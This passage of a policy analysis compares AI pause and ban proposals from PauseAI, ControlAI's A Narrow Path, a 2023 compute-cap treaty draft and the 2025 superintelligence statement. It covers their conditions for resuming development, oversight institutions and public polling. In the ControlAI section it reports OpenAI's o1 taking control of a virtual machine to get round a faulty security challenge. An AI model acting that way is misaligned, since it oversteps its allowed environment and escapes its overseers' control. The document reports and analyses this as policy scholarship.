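The same reasoning counts against PauseAI's call for the United States to pause without waiting for a treaty. In its article on what might go wrong, PauseAI says a national pause might be worse than no pause if it lets "potentially worse actors" reach human-level AI first. An American pause could still be a useful first step if a treaty followed soon, because most leading AI companies are in the United States. PauseAI does not say how long the United States should keep its pause in place if no treaty followed.

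### When work could resume

PauseAI proposes a pause of "indeterminate length" and contrasts it with the Future of Life Institute's "at least 6 months". It uses this difference to answer the common objection that a pause would let less careful companies catch up with the leaders. PauseAI agrees that this would be a fair concern about a time-based pause, but under its own plan, the companies that caught up still could not build anything until somebody could prove it safe.

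The article states the condition for ending the pause twice, in different words. In the passage on length, PauseAI writes that "we shouldn't unpause" before there is a broad consensus on how to develop frontier AI safely, both technically and democratically. A few lines later, it suggests that development should resume "when building provably safe AI becomes possible". The first statement makes both technical safety and democratic control necessary for resuming development, while the second makes technical safety sufficient.

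If a single company worked out how to build provably safe AI and kept the method to itself, the safety condition (S) would be met but the democratic control condition (D) would not. Work should then resume under the second statement but not under the first. The proposal's text supports the first reading. Both dated versions say that even controllable, safe AI needs "strong democratic control", and that a superintelligence is too powerful for any single company or country to control. The second statement is probably shorthand, although it sounds the most like a promise to developers.

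The standard of proof also varies. In the proposal, PauseAI requires a guarantee, which might mean either a broad expert consensus or a proof. These are different standards, because experts can agree on something false or doubt a proof that is correct. In an undated preview of the article, PauseAI asks only for a "good enough consensus" but wants it to cover aligned AI of any power. This would be harder to satisfy in one respect, because knowing how to make the next model safe would not be enough.

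Democratic control is just as hard to define. If no single country may control a superintelligence, a vote in one country's parliament cannot be enough. The coalition veto of April 2026 is a partial answer, since a large enough group of governments could block a deployment. But governments, including undemocratic ones, would hold that veto. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, instead proposes a ban on developing superintelligence that governments would lift only with broad scientific consensus and strong public approval. These conditions are nearly the same as those in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, but the group also asks for the agency, technical thresholds and approval of training runs in PauseAI's own proposal.

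PauseAI also accepts that the technical condition may never be met. Alignment "may be unsolvable", it writes, and "in that case, we should never allow training of such systems". The ban would continue for as long as developers fail to show that their systems are safe, even if nobody proves that alignment is impossible. The treaty measures therefore allow for a permanent pause, although the 2025 headline above them describes it as temporary.

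PauseAI also sees a danger here, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI could go too far and make all AI development taboo. Humanity would then lose the benefits of AI, including help against other existential risks. To prevent this, PauseAI proposes stating clearly when development should resume. That is sensible, but it works only if the conditions are consistent, and PauseAI's pages are inconsistent on whether proof of safety is enough without democratic control.

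### Learning from one approved run at a time

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belrose argues that work on alignment and work on capabilities are almost inseparable, and that alignment work may be unable to flourish while capabilities work is on hold. As evidence, she says that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and spent their time on theory, with poor results. If she is right, a strict pause that ends only with evidence of safety could prevent researchers from ever producing that evidence.

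PauseAI accepts much of this and gives it as one reason for letting the agency approve certain training runs. Researchers could then learn from larger systems, provided that someone could first assure their safety. PauseAI does not describe the procedure, but it might work like this. A developer would apply to train a model slightly larger than any that researchers had studied closely, and the agency would decide whether the evidence from those earlier models was good enough. Inspectors would supervise the run, and outside researchers would examine the new model. Their findings would become evidence for the next application. If each run could use at most twice as much computation as the last, going from 10^25 FLOP to Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 would take six approvals.

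This helps only if evidence from one model applies to the next. If dangerous abilities develop gradually, researchers will notice them early and the agency can stop in time. If they appear suddenly, safe results at one size are weak evidence about a model twice as large, and an honest agency would have to refuse to approve it. Requiring a guarantee makes refusal more likely, because the agency would have to be sure a model was safe before anyone could study it. To gather evidence this way, the agency would probably have to accept less than a guarantee for the smaller steps.

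However, Belrose's comparison with the years before 2020 has become weaker. A halt today would leave researchers with dozens of large general models that companies have already trained, since PauseAI does not ask anyone to delete them. Researchers could study these models for years without any new approval, but they could not study behaviour that appears only in stronger systems, which is what the pause is meant to address. If alignment remains unsolved, PauseAI suggests trying to increase human intelligence with other technologies.

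A draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a more detailed review procedure. Under Article IV, the treaty's agency could ask for copies of a model during training and halt a run, or a whole class of runs, if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour. A request would count as approved if the agency had not answered it within thirty days, unless the agency had given notice that it needed more time. PauseAI has not stated a default, but its demand for a guarantee suggests the opposite one, under which the pause would stay in force if an overworked agency fell behind.

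Approving runs one by one could also make the pause end gradually. PauseAI writes of pressing a "play" button, which implies that work would restart at a single moment, but it does not say who would press it. The agency might instead approve one run, then several, and eventually most of them. The pause would then become a licensing system, much like the one Tegmark wanted for AI, modeled on the licensing of medicines.

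### The pause as an instrument

In their 2026 appeal for funding, da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". The goal is to prevent a catastrophe, and they write that PauseAI would back a better way to do so if one emerged. They ask for a pause because it would gain time and because, in their view, a movement needs one demand that people can understand and defend, and cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

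PauseAI's demand could end in two ways. The halt would end on evidence that advanced AI is safe and under democratic control. PauseAI could also stop campaigning for the halt before there is such evidence, if another policy looked more likely to prevent a catastrophe. PauseAI's statements include no test for recognising a better policy. They also don't cover PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach.

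The appeal helps explain why the proposal leaves so much open. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI doesn't typically write policy. They leave detailed drafting to organisations such as ControlAI and MIRI, while their volunteers build public support. They ultimately want a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it. If governments ever negotiated such a treaty, someone other than PauseAI would probably write the clause on when training could resume.

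## A ban in stages: ControlAI's A Narrow Path

PauseAI leaves detailed policy to organisations such as ControlAI, which published its own plan in October 2024. *A Narrow Path* assumes in its summary that AI could cause human extinction, then asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, with countries acting together rather than one imposing its will. The case for the plan depends largely on that assumption, and readers who accept it can check whether each measure would work. The assumption covers how large the danger is but not whether a warning would come first.

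Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, explained the plan in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from the same month. He thought superintelligence was probably three to fifteen years away. He based the lower figure partly on a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the upper one allowed for slower progress. He did not think the exact date mattered much, because governments move so slowly that even five or ten years would be a tight deadline.

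### What the 20 years measure

In Phase 0, countries would immediately adopt laws and create regulators to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In Phase 1, they would set up international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing under rivalry between states or secret development. In Phase 2, scientists would work out how to build "transformative AI", powerful enough to reshape science and the economy but still under human control.

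Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the 20-year figure in Phase 0 was a "forcing function", meant to make the authors test their own proposals. They had to ask whether they expected the measures, taken together, to hold for that long, rather than settle for measures that merely seemed likely to help. The figure is therefore a standard for how durable the measures should be, not a date on which they would expire.

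Miotti chose 20 years because new institutions and new sciences take a long time to build, and he said people with experience of such work tended to find even that too short. The measures would also have to keep working for at least five years after the latest date by which he expected companies to build superintelligence if nobody stopped them.

He also thought that, with great effort, countries could finish the institutions, global coordination and scientific groundwork in less than 20 years. The later phases would then fall within the 20 years rather than follow them.

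### Four conditions for Phase 0

ControlAI's first condition is that AIs must not improve other AIs. Miotti considers it essential because an AI that can improve itself or others could soon outgrow any other limit. To limit the rule's scope, *A Narrow Path* coins the term "found systems" for programs, such as large language models, that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. The rule would stop one found system from improving another, but people could still improve AI, including with ordinary software.

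Miotti's example of a violation was GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5. Nvidia could still use AI to design chips, and an AI company could use it to transcribe meetings. The host, Gus Docker, asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses the code to improve the company's systems. Miotti called this a matter of degree and left such cases to the courts. He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work. How much the rule would restrict these companies depends largely on how courts decide such cases.

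The second condition rules out AIs that can break out of their environment. Miotti had expected this problem soon, and OpenAI reported something like it in September 2024, while he was developing the policy. In his account, OpenAI gave its o1 model a computer security challenge that turned out to be faulty. The model gained full control of a virtual machine, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It crossed one boundary but did not leave the server, and Miotti acknowledged that people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out. He wants outside inspectors to decide such cases. Developers would have to remove or contain the ability, and if they could not, Miotti said, the model "shouldn't be around".

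Under the third condition, nobody may build "unbounded" AIs, meaning systems whose abilities the developer cannot predict. Engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before they build it, but AI developers may discover new abilities in a system a year after releasing it. Narrow systems easily meet this condition. A model trained only on medical images to detect cancer will not hack computers, and AlphaFold only predicts the structure of proteins.

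Miotti thinks general systems could pass too, if developers could rule out each dangerous ability. A developer might show, for example, that a model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not learned it indirectly. That would be hard to show for a model trained on much of the internet. The rule would probably keep most general chatbots off the market until researchers found better ways to examine them.

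The fourth condition limits the general intelligence of AI systems, to keep them from becoming superhuman at general tasks. ControlAI would enforce it mainly through licences tied to the amount of computation. Governments would also cap the total computing power of each data centre. A developer who cheated would then have to smuggle in extra chips, and would still need years to train a much larger model. Miotti took this idea from nuclear arms control, where "breakout time" is the time a country would need to build a bomb after abandoning its commitments.

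ControlAI also proposes comparing AIs with remote workers, to account for better algorithms and for models such as o1 that do more of their computing while they answer. Regulators would treat a system that outperforms these workers as having crossed the computation threshold, however little computation it took to train.

This test could cover a lot of useful AI. Miotti expects AI to automate most labour at the current rate of progress, even without superintelligence, and ControlAI does not want to prevent that. Many systems capable of such automation would presumably beat remote workers at a wide range of tasks and so need a licence. Whether the fourth condition allows this automation depends on how readily the regulator grants licences.

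### Institutions to hold the ban in place

Phase 1 is meant to reassure each country that others will not race ahead while it limits its own AI development. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor stocks of computing power and check that countries enforce the four conditions. Countries would also monitor one another and impose sanctions on any that cheated.

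Powerful models would have to remain under the control of a few actors. Miotti argued that once dangerous AI had spread to every household, governments could prevent disaster only through far more intrusive surveillance. Developers therefore could not release the parameters of sufficiently powerful systems for anyone to download.

ControlAI also proposes a joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Its researchers would be allowed to do more advanced work than private companies, under security rules like those for state secrets, and member countries would share whatever proved safe. Unlike Yudkowsky's moratorium, the plan would let some of the riskiest work continue in one place. GUARD would need safeguards against creating superintelligence by accident.

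Docker asked why a country such as Nigeria would join if it could grow faster outside the agreement. Miotti pointed to the benefits from GUARD, but he accepted that a powerful tool for chemistry and biology could also help someone design a new pathogen. He also accepted that GUARD might have to restrict such results to member governments. The more powerful a discovery, the stronger the case for restricting it, so members could not know in advance how much they would receive.

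Miotti's precedents for cooperation are nuclear inspections, the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning. Cloning is the weakest of these because it had no large industry behind it when countries banned it, whereas by his own account a handful of companies are investing tens of billions of dollars in superintelligence. He still considers cooperation necessary because he thinks the alternative is for one country to force the rest to stop, which among nuclear powers could lead to nuclear war.

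### A science of intelligence

Phase 2 is based on an analogy with temperature. People could tell hot from cold long before they had thermometers, and a science of heat grew out of crude comparisons, such as putting one hand in warm water and the other in cold. Miotti believes AI is still at the stage before thermometers, since developers cannot predict how large a model must be to learn to persuade people or write code as well as a professional.

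Many existing tests only rank one AI against another. Miotti would rather know whether a model can do 80 or 90 per cent of a salesperson's job, because policymakers could use the answer. Repeated measurements of this kind might eventually lead to a theory for predicting a system's abilities before anyone builds it. Researchers would also need ways to specify what a system must never do and to prove mathematically that it will not do it. Engineers already do this for some military helicopter software, though at great cost. Miotti thinks partial proofs, valid under stated assumptions, would be a useful start.

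Docker doubted that the theory could come first. Inventors built steam engines and improved them through trial and error before anyone had a good theory of heat. Miotti replied that research can combine experiment and theory, and that scientists could begin by measuring existing systems. This answers part of the objection. Such measurements can show how abilities have grown so far, but the ban would stop researchers from observing the point at which AI becomes superintelligent, so they would have to extrapolate to find it.

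### Success in year 8, failure in year 21

*A Narrow Path* bases the move from one phase to the next on achievements rather than dates. According to its summary, humanity can turn to Phase 2 once it has prevented rogue superintelligence and has a stable international system in place. Transformative AI would come after that, once scientific results allowed it. The summary does not state who would declare a phase complete, or how long the system would have to last to count as stable. The phases would overlap, because GUARD would begin research in Phase 1 and Miotti wants governments to start measuring AI now.

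If the science succeeded in year 8, developers could presumably begin building controllable transformative AI, but the ban on superintelligence would not necessarily end. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the goal of Phase 2 was "transformative AI, not super intelligence". He also said a mature science could help to enforce a permanent limit. Scientists would find the level at which AI becomes superintelligent and set the limit a safety margin below it.

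Other remarks of his suggest that the ban could end. He said that humanity cannot risk superintelligence "until we know how to control it". He also agreed with Docker's suggestion that nobody should develop it for as long as it takes to understand and align such systems. These remarks make knowing how to control superintelligence a necessary condition for building it. He never said that this knowledge would be sufficient, and neither the interview nor the summary contains a promise to lift the ban once scientists have it.

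Neither source has a rule for what happens after 20 years either. Miotti spoke of preventing superintelligence for "at least" 20 years, so the ban could continue if the science had failed by then. *A Narrow Path* expresses confidence that its measures would hold for 20 years. That confidence would be harder to extend further, because cheaper chips and better algorithms might require stronger measures by then.

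### The treaty draft of 2023

An earlier text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has a clearer clause on ending the halt. It presents a draft treaty that Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil while working at the AI company Conjecture. The draft sets two thresholds for the computation used to develop a system. Above the Danger Threshold, initially 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to follow safety rules such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities. Above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit AI systems.

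Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was already 21 times the Moratorium Threshold when Miotti and Wasil drafted their treaty. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's letter, the treaty would also have banned the possession and use of systems above the limit. The draft has no exemption for existing models, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4 in any country that joined. PauseAI later chose a limit ten times as high as the Moratorium Threshold.

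States would meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. Miotti and Wasil expected that both thresholds would need to be lowered as algorithms improved. The treaty would come into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, so two countries could start without waiting for others.

Under Article VI, an international agency "may" lift the Moratorium Threshold if it acquires "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence can be built and deployed safely. Resumption therefore depends on evidence, but the word "may" allows the agency to refuse even when the evidence is good. In the preamble, Miotti and Wasil say that such systems should come only after the world has the necessary governance measures.

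The clause has three weaknesses. First, states would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating the agency, so the moratorium could begin before anyone had the power to lift it on such evidence. Second, the agency would judge the success of its own research into controlling powerful AI. Third, Article II bans human-level AI and superintelligence separately from the computation threshold, while Article VI mentions lifting only the threshold. Under a literal reading, the agency could remove the threshold and superintelligence would still be illegal. Miotti and Wasil probably meant the evidence to end both bans, but the draft does not make that explicit.

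A single state could leave the treaty sooner if it declared that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests and gave six months' notice. It could do this even if no one had shown that advanced AI was safe.

### Objections to the plan

When the authors posted their summary of *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong in October 2024, one reader objected to the ban on AIs improving AIs. He argued that it added little protection beyond the other three conditions and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to matter. He preferred a plan with a lower "safety tax", the burden that safety rules place on useful work, and more "reactive policy". He did not define "reactive policy", but the phrase suggests rules that tighten once a danger appears, whereas ControlAI wants restrictions in force beforehand.

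The authors replied that their definition of found systems limited the rule to a small share of AI activities and did not affect most harmless software. The reader answered that the definition seemed to cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, so the rule was still "fairly onerous".

Both sides were partly right. The definition does cover ChatGPT, but the rule would restrict its use only for improving other found systems, and somebody who asked it to plan a holiday or check a contract would notice no change. The burden would fall almost entirely on companies that build AI, and it would be heavy because programming is a large part of their work. Those are the companies whose progress ControlAI wants to slow. ControlAI's reply therefore answered the complaint about the burden on society but not the one about political resistance.

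Another commenter thought the plan's main weakness was its reliance on monitoring large data centres, which would do little to stop people from improving algorithms. The four conditions go beyond computation for this reason, but an inspector can find a large data centre more easily than an idea shared by a few researchers. A third reader checked four factual claims from the plan's introduction and found adequate support for only two. A Narrow Path cited an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test to support its claim that AI can now rival humanity. Poor sourcing weakens the case for the plan's central assumption, though it does not make the policies unworkable.

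ControlAI later invited criticism of the plan through a policy competition with the research organisation Apart Research. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* reproduces a June 2025 entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who examined the plan's six policies. He found that its definitions were vague and that states had too few incentives to sign the treaty. He thought that even with his improvements, the plan would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer agreed that Phase 0 lacked incentives. This is partly because countries would accept restrictions in Phase 0, but GUARD would offer them its benefits only in Phase 1.

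National enforcement would be particularly difficult in China. ControlAI wants regulators that are independent of politicians, but an agency in a one-party state can hardly overrule the party's leaders. Inspectors from outside the country could partly compensate for this, but they too belong to the later phase.

### From the plan to a bill

In 2025 ControlAI turned the plan into a short proposal for lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Under the proposal, governments would give their AI safety institutes the legal powers of a regulator. It keeps close versions of all four conditions, although the limit on general intelligence is now a direct ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. A regulator could revoke a violator's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

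| | Miotti's treaty draft, 2023 | *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | ControlAI's brief, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | A treaty between at least two states | National measures | National regulators |
| Control of computation | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Licences and data-centre caps | Training licence above 10^25 FLOP |
| Stated period | None | At least 20 years | None |
| Clause on lifting the ban | Agency may lift the threshold on compelling evidence | None in the summary | None |

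Developers would need a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as in PauseAI's proposal. To get one, they would have to present detailed plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting a system down. Data centres and cloud companies would need a separate licence to operate more than 10^17 FLOP per second, or about a hundred chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. A third licence would cover applications built on licensed models, and approval would be automatic for those that did not make the model significantly more capable.

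The first two figures show how breakout time might work. A data centre just below the limit, running continuously at full speed, would reach the training threshold after

10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds,

or a little over three years. Ten such centres working together could in theory do it in under four months. Miotti had argued in the podcast that training across distant sites is inefficient, so the real time would be longer, but regulators would still have to look for groups of small centres as well as single large ones.

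ControlAI would also create an AI Safety Board, called the AI Security Board in its version for Britain, to set the thresholds and order shutdowns. This partly meets the concern of a LessWrong reader that companies would hesitate to switch off their own models in an emergency because of the cost. The board could give the order, although the company might still have to carry it out.

The brief does not mention the three phases or the 20 years, and it sets no condition for ending the ban on superintelligence. A developer could use evidence of safety to get permission for a less capable system, but the ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks has no exception for systems shown to be safe. A law without an expiry date normally stays in force until a legislature changes it, so in practice parliament could vote to end the ban regardless of the state of the science.

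*The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's campaign guide, retained some of the staged structure as of February 2026. Countries would first adopt bans at home and then build support for an international treaty, which roughly matches the move from Phase 0 to Phase 1. ControlAI still cites *A Narrow Path* as the groundwork, but the campaign page omits Phase 2 and its science of intelligence. Miotti also calls for a ban in the title of a September 2026 opinion piece. The campaign may concentrate on the first part of the plan because lawmakers can pass a ban without waiting for the scientific breakthrough that Phase 2 requires.

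By then ControlAI had drafted bills for Britain and the United States and tested its approach on British lawmakers. It reported that more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties, over a third of those it had briefed, had backed the campaign in less than three months. That implies it had briefed roughly 60 people at most, while the House of Commons alone has 650 members. Those who agreed to a meeting may also have been more worried about AI than their colleagues.

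ControlAI says these supporters recognise the risk of extinction and favour binding regulation of the most powerful AI. *A Narrow Path* proposes more than that. A member of Parliament could agree with both points and still vote against a ban on superintelligence, especially one designed to last 20 years.

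## A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it: the 2025 superintelligence statement

ControlAI's plan relies on licences, inspections and new institutions to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a similar ban in one sentence that mentions none of these. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that is "not lifted before" two conditions hold. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and the project must also have "strong public buy-in".

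### Two necessary conditions

The signatories name nothing that has to happen before the ban begins, so it has no start condition. The words "not lifted before" make both end conditions necessary, but not sufficient even together. If L means that governments have lifted the ban, S that the scientific consensus exists and P that the public has given its support, then

L → (S and P).

The ban would stay in force while scientists were divided or the public was opposed, even if the other condition was met. If both conditions were met, governments could still keep the ban for another reason without contradicting the statement. The statement sets no deadline, so the ban would never end if either condition was never met.

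The first condition is strict because it requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not just that they could. Even if every expert accepted a method that one company published, they might still doubt that its rivals would use it. Miotti's 2023 treaty draft was more lenient, because its agency needed only compelling evidence that safe development was possible.

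FLI does not say who would judge whether the conditions hold. "Broad" consensus could mean agreement among most AI researchers or among most of the smaller group who study safety, and "the public" could mean one country's or the world's. It is also unclear what should happen if the consensus broke down after governments had lifted the ban.

In the press release, Hardin paraphrases the demand as a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in". This omits the requirement for scientific consensus and replaces "not before" with "until". A developer could read it as a promise, which the signatories did not make, that a safe and popular project may go ahead.

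### What the ban would stop in 2026

The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have been easier to apply. Any lab about to train a model more powerful than GPT-4 would have had to wait, whatever it hoped to build. The ban proposed in 2025 covers only the development of superintelligence, so no lab would have to stop until somebody decided that its project qualified.

Suppose a company starts a large training run in 2026 to make a general model somewhat better than its last one. The letter's wording would rule this out. The 2025 statement would rule it out only if the model would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Superhuman mathematics and programming would not be enough if people were still better at several other cognitive tasks. Under the looser definition in FLI's press release, "most cognitive tasks", the same model might qualify.

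Max Tegmark, FLI's president, described a rough measure of progress towards AGI on the Doom Debates podcast episode *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (21 November 2025). He had worked on it with the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others. In the transcript from the host, Liron Shapira, Tegmark says that GPT-4 was 27 per cent of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57 per cent. Later models have presumably come closer to AGI and to superintelligence, but a company could still say that it expected its next model to fall short, and nobody could be sure until the training run was over.

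The ban might cover the same run at a laboratory whose stated goal is superintelligence. FLI says that many leading companies have this goal for the coming decade. The survey text in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll that FLI released with the statement, names Meta and OpenAI as companies that have said they intend to build superhuman AI. If "development" includes all work towards the goal, the ban would already cover much of what such a lab does. But the lab could avoid the ban by describing its goal differently, and a rival could do an identical run and call the product a coding assistant. Tegmark complained in the debate that people already stretch the word "superintelligence", and that Mark Zuckerberg had made it sound like something to do with Meta's glasses.

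In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, interprets the ban as covering any action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause" of superintelligence. He says this is not a call to pause now. He points out that the statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. People who expect superintelligence sooner would have to apply his test to the next training run.

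| What "development" covers | The 2026 run at an ordinary AI company | The same run at a lab that aims for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Only building the system itself | Allowed, unless the model is likely to qualify | Allowed, unless the model is likely to qualify |
| Any step with a substantial chance of producing it directly | Depends on the estimated chance | Depends on the estimated chance |
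| All work intended to lead to it | Allowed | Forbidden now |

Under the first reading, and probably the second, the ban could start today without forbidding anything for some time. This affects whether its supporters could still expect a warning first. The third reading would halt work immediately, but it depends on what companies say about themselves.

### A global ban or a safety requirement

Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney who signed the statement, favours something like the third reading. She wrote in Asia Times that the statement calls for superintelligence research to stop, and contrasted this "unequivocal call for a global ban" with the "temporary pause" of 2023. The Future of Life Institute also used "ban" in its newsletter headline, as did Transformer in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

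The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* also reported Stuart Russell's denial that the statement was a ban "in the usual sense". Williams is right that the ban has no fixed length, but a ban with conditions for lifting it is hardly unequivocal. Russell is right that safety could help to end the ban, but calling it a safety requirement leaves out the condition of public support. A company with flawless safety measures would still have to wait if most people did not want superintelligence.

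The signatories also disagree about whether the ban should ever end. In the press release, Yoshua Bengio describes what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to regard the ban as a stage on the way there. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the first condition can never be met. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and completely unnecessary, and proof of safety would answer only his objection about danger.

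Such differences are not surprising, since the signatories include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They also include Nobel laureates, the pope's adviser on AI, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tegmark said in the debate that the many early signatories he had talked to had signed for different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw losing control of AI as a threat to national security. Bannon worried that machines would make American workers obsolete and dependent on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. A technical solution to the control problem might therefore satisfy Mullen but would give Bannon little reason to change his mind.

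### What the poll asked

FLI used the poll to argue that the public does not currently support superintelligence. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, weighted the results to match the population, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

The pollsters described superhuman AI as AI that would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and gave examples such as inventing new technologies and improving itself. They told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. The last point may have alarmed some respondents, but the survey also asked about benefits, and a majority considered each one listed a good reason to develop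 the technology.

| View on developing superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous answers | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder | about 4% |

Bryson Gillette combined the fourth and fifth groups into 16 per cent. The 11 per cent figure is that total minus the 5 per cent that FLI reported separately.

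The headline figure in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is 64 per cent, which combines the first two groups. Only the second group, 34 per cent, chose something close to the statement's conditional ban. The first group wanted a permanent ban, and many of them might refuse their "buy-in" even after scientists were satisfied. FLI's press release described the whole 64 per cent as wanting scientific agreement first, but the second answer, as Bryson Gillette reported it, requires confirmation without specifying whose.

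FLI described the 5 per cent who answered "as quickly as possible" as supporters of the status quo, which it called fast and unregulated. But someone content with how AI companies work today could just as well have chosen "normal business processes", and counting both groups would raise support for the status quo to 16 per cent. In the press release, Tegmark claimed that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone outside the 5 per cent, even people who gave ambiguous answers or none.

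In another part of the survey, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. The two groups must overlap by at least

73 + 64 − 100 = 37 per cent.

More than a third of respondents therefore supported both continued development and a halt. Many were probably expressing a general wish for caution, and their support for a pause is weak evidence that they would prefer a pause to strict regulation.

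The AI Policy Institute later did ask voters to compare approaches. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) reports that most of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026 preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to either an outright ban or no rules at all. This is consistent with the earlier result, because only 30 per cent had wanted superhuman AI banned for good, and the later poll covered AI more broadly.

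### Critics and their answers

Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate, had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He called both the ban and the idea of superintelligence "nebulous". He thought legislators would have to define superintelligence in law to enforce a ban, and would end up prohibiting things people want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences and surpassed every human at programming and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous. He put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent, while Tegmark put the chance of humans losing control at over 90 per cent if governments did nothing.

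Ball's second objection, which does not depend on those estimates, was that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculation alone, so somebody has to build at least large parts of it under controlled conditions. If a ban allowed only one approved group to do this, he argued, that group would have a monopoly, perhaps as part of a "global governmental cartel". Nora Belrose had already raised the research problem in her case against a pause, and Ball added the political danger of such a monopoly.

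This objection explains a remark by Ball that surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had opposed superintelligence permanently, but he was worried about waiting for proof of safety. Kokotajlo had assumed that the proof requirement was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who reported the exchange, doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. But Ball's position is consistent, because only a conditional ban requires someone to test superintelligence.

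Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd, because Krishnan had said he did not expect even AGI any time soon. If AGI is not close, a ban on superintelligence would leave companies free to do almost everything they were planning. Krishnan's description fits only if the ban also covers earlier steps, and the statement does not specify whether it does.

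One of Mowshowitz's readers attacked the second condition, asking whether any technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever met both. Nobody had to obtain public consent before inventing the mobile phone, though people adopted it quickly. A supporter of the statement would have to show why superintelligence deserves different treatment, and most would probably point to the risk of extinction.

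Several signatories and sympathisers defended the vagueness. The writer Scott Alexander argued that people can establish that many of them share a concern before they work out specific plans. Tegmark said that FLI had kept the statement vague on purpose. By his account, people agreed that there should be a law against child pornography before experts settled the age limit and other definitions. He had earlier made the same point about child labour, and Ball had replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice. In both precedents, agreement on a ban did come before the definitions, but what people wanted to ban already existed, so legislators had real examples to work from.

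In the debate, Tegmark also returned to his 2023 idea of approving AI systems like medicines, because such a law would not need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to show, for example, that a system would not escape human control or teach terrorists to make biological weapons. He compared this to nuclear power, where a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it starts building a reactor.

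Ball correctly remarked that this was a licensing system rather than a ban. It would apply to any system that plausible experts considered potentially harmful, a much wider scope than superintelligence. Its end condition would be easier to meet, because a company that satisfied the experts would get its permit without a separate test of public support. Tegmark's answer to the problem of definition works for this proposal but not for the statement that people had signed. In his closing remarks, Ball noted that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the statement itself.

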